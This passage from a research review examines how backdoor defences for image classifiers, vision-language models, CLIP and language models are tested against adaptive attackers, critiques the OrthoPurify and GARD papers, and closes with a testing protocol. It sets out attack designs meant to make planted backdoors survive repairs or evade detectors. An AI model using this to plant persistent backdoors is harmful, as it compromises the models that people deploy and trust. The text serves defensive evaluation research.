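They adapted this repair from a method for image classifiers, and a version designed for retrievers might work better. But a defender who saw the planted trigger fail on every example could easily have concluded that the original backdoor was gone too.

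### Planted backdoors and real ones

In all these tests, researchers had planted the backdoor and knew its trigger, because they couldn't have measured the attack success rate without it. TrojAI's hidden repair rounds were closer to a real defender's situation, and repairs of language models scored poorly in them.

The way researchers plant these backdoors may make them easier to remove. Min and colleagues poisoned 500 instructions and trained only a small adapter. Four of the models in the BEEAR tests learned their backdoor from 107 harmful instructions. One of these four scored 3.62 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.37 for the original model. A real attacker would try to avoid such an obvious drop in performance. Gaperon is the only model in these repair tests whose backdoors were planted during pretraining.

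It's unclear whether a backdoor from pretraining would still work by the time a model reaches its users. Souly and colleagues didn't put their poisoned models through realistic safety training. In a separate test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. They describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. One group found that backdoors from pretraining survived later fine-tuning, but only in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues didn't plant their backdoors during pretraining.

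These repairs have also been tested only on models with up to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. If backdoors are harder to remove from larger models, as *Sleeper Agents* found, repairs that work on small models may fail on the ones most people use.

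## How defences are tested against attackers who know them, 2019 to 2026

Most of the attacks in these tests predate the defences. An attacker who has read a defence's paper and run its code could do better, and a defender needs to know how much better. Researchers borrowed their approach to this question from work on evasion attacks.

### Lessons from evasion attacks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the main principles. The designers of a defence should state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because otherwise no experiment could disprove their claims. They should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out from the model's outputs. The designers should also try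 as hard as they can to defeat their own defence. Running existing attacks on default settings isn't enough, because the attacks' inventors tuned them against older defences.

Random testing can't replace this search. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker looks for one deliberately.

An attack can also fail because it contains a mistake, so Carlini and colleagues list checks for such mistakes. Allowing larger changes to the input should never lower the attack's success rate, and allowing very large ones should bring it close to 100%. Doubling the length of the search should not change the result. An adaptive attack should do better than every fixed one. When a check fails, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure to beat the defence is weak evidence that the defence works.

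By 2020 nearly every new defence against evasion came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 defences they picked from leading conferences, although almost all had passed such tests. They read each paper and its code, guessed which assumption might fail, wrote a loss function that measured success against that assumption, and revised the attack after each attempt.

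Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. One defence flagged an image if random noise changed the prediction too much, or if changing the prediction took too many gradient steps. Its designers had tested it with an attack that minimised four losses at once. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one loss would outweigh the others. They instead took an altered image that the network misclassified with high confidence and searched for a mix of it and the original that passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the defence flagged none of the images.

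They call a loss consistent if a better score always means a stronger attack. Many adaptive tests use a loss that isn't consistent, so even a perfect search would not find a working attack. They also warn against reusing a successful attack as a template, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, an automated collection of attacks, only partly defeated two defences that they broke completely by hand.

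This cycle continues for defences against evasion. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no such defence yet combines practical robustness, proven guarantees and the ability to work on large models.

### When the attacker has to move first

An evasion attacker chooses an input after the model is finished and its defences are in place. A backdoor attacker usually has to poison the data or hand over the model before the defender acts. The defender can then choose a method, its settings and its random numbers, but doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure whether the repair worked.

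The attacker can rehearse. Let $P(\theta)$ be the weights that a repair produces from the weights $\theta$. A supply-chain attacker would like to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\mathcal L_{\text{trig}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{trig}}\big(P(\theta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on ordinary images and $\mathcal L_{\text{trig}}$ the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. The last term makes the attack adaptive, because it rewards a backdoor that still works after the repair. By the chain rule, its gradient is

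$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L_{\text{trig}}\big(P(\theta)\big)=\left(\frac{\partial P}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{trig}}\big(P(\theta)\big)$$

A repair may take thousands of training steps, and calculating $\partial P/\partial\theta$ exactly means tracking how a small change to the weights carries through all of them. Attackers therefore avoid the exact calculation. They can simulate a short version of the repair or, like Grond, train the network to hide whatever the defence looks for. They can also train many backdoored networks, run the real repair on each, and deliver the one whose backdoor survives best.

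A data-poisoning attacker has less control, but can still defeat a defence. TED is a detector that follows an input through the network's layers and measures how close its activations are to those of its predicted class. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind TED, reports that the Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks evade TED. Their new version makes more use of class labels and gives more weight to the most informative layers. It reached a precision above 90% against both attacks and against a new one they designed, in which one trigger can lead to several different classes. But they did not test an attack aimed at the two changes they made to TED. Their new attack combines known poisoning tricks, and its loss targets neither change.

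### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and found that 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. These figures don't measure how good the tests were, and the 13 defeated evasion defences show that a weak adaptive test can be badly misleading.

The other tests in these papers were narrow too. About 73% of the defences relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. A typical paper used three datasets, one to three kinds of network and one to five attacks. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and none of the top five was newer than 2021. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run.

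Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, which took over 170 days of computing time. They tested 16 defences against the BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus attacks, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with three convolutional networks and one vision transformer.

The next table gives results, in per cent, for eight of the defences at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over attacks and networks. Trap and Replace is designed to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network, which the defender then replaces. Metasift is designed to pick out a clean subset of the training data. Without an attack or a defence, the four networks averaged 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

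| Defence | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, ASR | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| PDB | 62.2 | 22.0 | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| CBD | 46.4 | 13.2 | 30.5 | 58.9 |
| I-BAU | 38.6 | 25.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Metasift | 12.2 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 55.0 | 79.6 | 15.5 | 97.7 |
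| BadExpert | 82.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |

NAD and PDB gave the best balance on CIFAR-100, but neither was usable on ImageNet. NAD left a clean accuracy of 0.1%, which is what a network scores on 1,000 classes if it always predicts the same one. The ASR of such a network is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether it always predicts the target class, so NAD's average of 50% is meaningless. Metasift ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100 but worked almost perfectly on ImageNet.

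Some of these collapses occur even without a backdoor. I-BAU reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to 1.2% when the training data contained no poison. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, whereas a defender who saw accuracy collapse would try others. BadExpert's failure is more dangerous in practice because accuracy stayed high, so the defender would have no reason to suspect that the backdoor still worked.

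Results also depended on the type of network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. On MNIST, many defences that preserved accuracy on convolutional networks lowered it considerably on the transformer.

The choice of trigger mattered little on MNIST but much more on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB reduced the ASR of the simpler triggers to 1% or less, so most of their average ASR in the table comes from the harder triggers. The defences that reduced Narcissus's ASR the most, such as AIBD and Metasift, left clean accuracy below 10%. Trap and Replace was a better compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

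These numbers depend on how well the attack worked without a defence. On CIFAR-100, Blended had an average undefended ASR of 37% to 51% on the convolutional networks and 99% on the transformer, so an ASR of 40% after a repair could mean that the repair did nothing. On ImageNet, Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time with no defence, because even poisoning every image in one of the 1,000 classes poisons only 0.1% of the data.

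To measure how consistent a defence is, Abad and colleagues calculate how far its ASR on each dataset lies from its average over all three:

$$\text{MADS}=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\big|\text{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\big|$$

Here $E$ is the number of experiments, $|D|$ the number of datasets and $\mu_e$ the average ASR in experiment $e$. If the ASRs on three datasets are 10%, 20% and 60%, they differ from the 30% average by 20, 10 and 30 points, and the score is 20. Lower scores are better. But the score doesn't measure clean accuracy, so a defence can score well by ruining the network on every dataset. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the best scores, although the first two badly damaged accuracy on ImageNet and PDB didn't finish on that dataset.

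Results can differ greatly between runs of the same experiment. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times, and the attack success rate varied widely for more than half the defences, while clean accuracy was mostly stable.

These retests measure how well defences generalise to other datasets, networks and triggers. They don't measure adaptive robustness, because the five attacks are fixed. The exception is the test of WaNet against Neural Cleanse, which WaNet was built to evade. An adaptive attacker could always use the most effective of the five, so at these settings the defences would do no better against an adaptive attacker than against that attack, and might do much worse.

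### OrthoPurify: a penalty for standing out

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* includes one of the more informative adaptive tests. Its defence, OrthoPurify, repairs models that describe images or answer questions about them. The attacker fine-tunes the adapter, the part that passes image features to the language model, so that a trigger in the picture makes the model output a fixed phrase. The defender has the adapter's original weights, so they can calculate the change $\Delta W$ that the attacker made. They also fine-tune the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean samples to see how training on clean data changes the weights.

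OrthoPurify then takes the ten main directions of each change. If $V_b$ holds those of the suspect change as columns and $V_c$ those of the honest one, a singular value decomposition gives the angles $\varphi_i$ between them:

$$V_b^\top V_c = P\,\operatorname{diag}(\cos\varphi_1,\dots,\cos\varphi_{10})\,Q^\top$$

An angle near 0 means that both changes share a direction, and one near 90 degrees means that only the suspect change has it. In all six fixed attacks tested, most angles were below 30 degrees and at least one was above 70. OrthoPurify treats every direction with an angle above 50 degrees as part of the backdoor and removes it in one step:

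$$W' = W-\Delta W\,DD^\top$$

where the columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions. This brought the ASR of all six attacks to 0% on two models and two tasks.

The obvious adaptive attack keeps the angles small. The attacker adds a penalty to the training loss for any part of the change that lies outside the honest directions:

$$\mathcal L+\lambda\,\big\lVert \Delta W\,(I-V_cV_c^\top)\big\rVert_F^2$$

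The table gives the ASR in per cent for a BadNets trigger at different penalty weights $\lambda$ and angle thresholds.

| $\lambda$ | No defence | 50° (default) | 30° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 15.6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 99.2 | 95.3 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

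The attack defeated OrthoPurify at its default threshold, even with a weak penalty. OrthoPurify's designers then lowered the threshold to 20 degrees, which removed the backdoor at every $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was 0.28 or more, the backdoor failed even without a defence. They conclude that the attacker cannot avoid a trade-off between hiding the backdoor and keeping it working.

That conclusion is too strong, because the defender adjusted the threshold after seeing the attack and the attacker had no chance to respond. The attacker's loss is also not consistent in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues describe. The share of a direction that lies outside the honest ones is $\sin^2\varphi$, which is 59% at 50 degrees and 12% at 20 degrees. The penalty applies to this whole share, even when the angle is below the defence's threshold. A better attack would penalise only angles above 20 degrees,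 so that the backdoor could use any angle the defence accepts.

The ASR without a defence fell suddenly from 93.8% to 5.5% when $\lambda$ rose by only 0.01, to 0.28. The table has one result for each value, so this could be a real limit or an unstable training run. Repeating the runs, or raising the penalty gradually during training, would help to tell which.

A second adaptive attack tried to push the backdoor out of the ten directions that OrthoPurify examines by penalising their size. Before the repair, the ASR stayed above 99% at all six penalty weights. OrthoPurify cut it to 0% in all cases but one, where it fell to 7.6%. The penalty shrinks the directions needed for ordinary captions as much as those of the backdoor, so it does not specifically push the backdoor out of the ten directions. An attacker could instead learn the ordinary task first and then train the backdoor only in the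 remaining directions. The paper's other results suggest that this might work, since several of the fixed attacks kept a high ASR when OrthoPurify examined only three directions.

The lower threshold may also worsen performance on ordinary inputs. At 20 degrees, changes in the score for ordinary captions ranged from a gain of 5.4 points to a loss of 8.5, from starting scores between 113 and 125. The designers tested clean models only at 50 degrees, where one of four scores fell noticeably, from 71.03 to 66.93. Benign fine-tuning often produces angles between 20 and 30 degrees, so a 20-degree threshold would probably remove more of the useful directions from a clean model.

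The OrthoPurify paper introduces both the defence and the two attacks, and tests the attacks with one trigger on one model and one task. It tries a reasonable range of penalty weights, which many papers don't, and reports the results that count against the defence's default setting. But it doesn't combine the two penalties or try a stronger attack against the new threshold.

### GARD: rehearsing the repair

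Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, tested their defence against an attacker who simulates the repair. GARD is for models such as CLIP, which represent images and texts as lists of numbers and match them by similarity. It alters each clean image in two ways, with a faint change to the whole picture and with a small patch, each chosen to shift the image's representation as far as possible. It then trains the model to move the altered images' representations back to the original's. With 20,000 clean images, GARD reduced the ASR of six fixed attacks to below 1% on two networks.

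In the first adaptive attack, the attacker copies the model every five training steps, applies two updates of GARD to the copy, and checks whether the trigger still works. The attacker then uses the copy's gradient to change the original model. In the second, the attacker runs GARD's searches while training the model not to react to what they find, so that GARD later has less to correct. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for two base attacks. BadCLIP uses an optimised patch as its trigger, and BadVision uses a faint pattern over the whole image.

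| Attack | BadCLIP, before GARD | BadCLIP, after | BadVision, before GARD | BadVision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.94 | 0.82 | 99.56 | 0.63 |
| Simulated repair | 99.58 | 0.01 | 99.84 | 0.76 |
| Suppressed signal | 97.01 | 0.09 | 99.77 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues take these results as evidence that GARD is robust. But in three of the four cases, the attack designed to survive GARD left a lower ASR than the ordinary attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an adaptive attack beats the fixed ones. This attack failed that check, so it may have been too weak to test the defence.

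The attacker simulates only two of the roughly 3,125 updates GARD makes in ten passes over 20,000 images, in batches of 64. Suppose each update weakened the backdoor by 0.1%. After two updates, 99.8% of it would remain, so the attacker would notice almost nothing, but after 3,125 only about 4% would remain. The attacker also leaves out $\partial P/\partial\theta$, treating any change to the original weights as if it carried over in full to the repaired ones. In this example, this approximation is nearly correct for two updates but wrong by a factor of more than 20 for the whole repair.

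The second attack has a different problem: it partly carries out GARD's repair, because it also trains the model not to react to GARD's altered images. The ordinary attack objective keeps the trigger working before the repair, but the loss has no term for keeping the backdoor working afterwards.

A simpler attack would avoid both problems. GARD takes 42.5 minutes on one graphics card, so an attacker could run the repair more than 30 times a day on different backdoored models and develop whichever backdoor survived best. The attacker could also look for a trigger unlike those GARD's two searches look for. None of the six fixed attacks distorts the image as WaNet does, and SAU failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet because the trigger lay outside the range SAU searched. Wang and colleagues designed both adaptive attacks themselves. They report one result for each base attack and don't show how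 it changes with the weight of the added loss.

In their other experiments, GARD failed under some conditions. With 1,000 clean images instead of 20,000, it left an ASR of 87.59% for BadVision and 14.62% for BadCLIP. Adding a single poisoned image to the 20,000 clean ones raised BadCLIP's ASR after repair from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. GARD assumes a trusted clean set, so poisoning that set falls outside its stated assumptions. But a defender who collects 20,000 images from the internet would find it hard to guarantee that none is poisoned.

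### A protocol for testing a repair

These cases suggest a practical way to test a repair against an attacker who knows it:

1. **Fix the rules before the attack.** The tester states what the attacker knows and controls, and the defender chooses settings using only what a real defender could measure, such as clean accuracy. If the defender changes a setting after seeing the attack, as OrthoPurify's designers did, the attacker gets another turn.

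2. **Give both sides the same effort.** Abad and colleagues recommend equal tuning for all the defences in a comparison, and the attack needs it too. A designer who spends months on a defence and tries one setting of the attack has mostly measured that difference in effort.

3. **Try attacks with different aims.** One can reward a backdoor that survives the repair, another can hide what the defence measures, and a third can use a trigger outside the range that the defence searches. At least one should run the complete repair. Someone other than the defence's designers should attempt an attack as well, since designers may share a blind spot with their own defence.

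4. **Measure each attack without the defence.** The undefended model should learn from the same poisoned data under the same conditions as the defended one. Otherwise a low ASR may only mean that the attack never worked, as with Narcissus on ImageNet.

5. **Run everything on clean models too.** Never-poisoned twins reveal how much accuracy the repair costs when there is nothing to remove. Trying the trigger on a clean model reveals whether it needs a backdoor at all, a question that remains open for Grond on ImageNet.

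6. **Make the attack stronger until it succeeds.** The tester can raise the poisoning rate, strengthen the trigger or shrink the defender's clean set. The point at which the defence fails is more informative than a single ASR near zero. If the attack never succeeds, even with overwhelming advantages, the tester should look for a mistake in the attack.

7. **Repeat the runs and report the spread.** The average matters most for a data-poisoning attacker, who can't choose how the victim's training turns out. A supply-chain attacker can train several models and deliver the best. If each backdoor independently has a 20% chance of surviving the repair, an attacker who trains ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one that does.

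8. **Test the model again after the repair.** Retuning, with a clean model as a control, can expose a backdoor that an attacker designed to look dead after the repair and return when the owner next fine-tunes the model.
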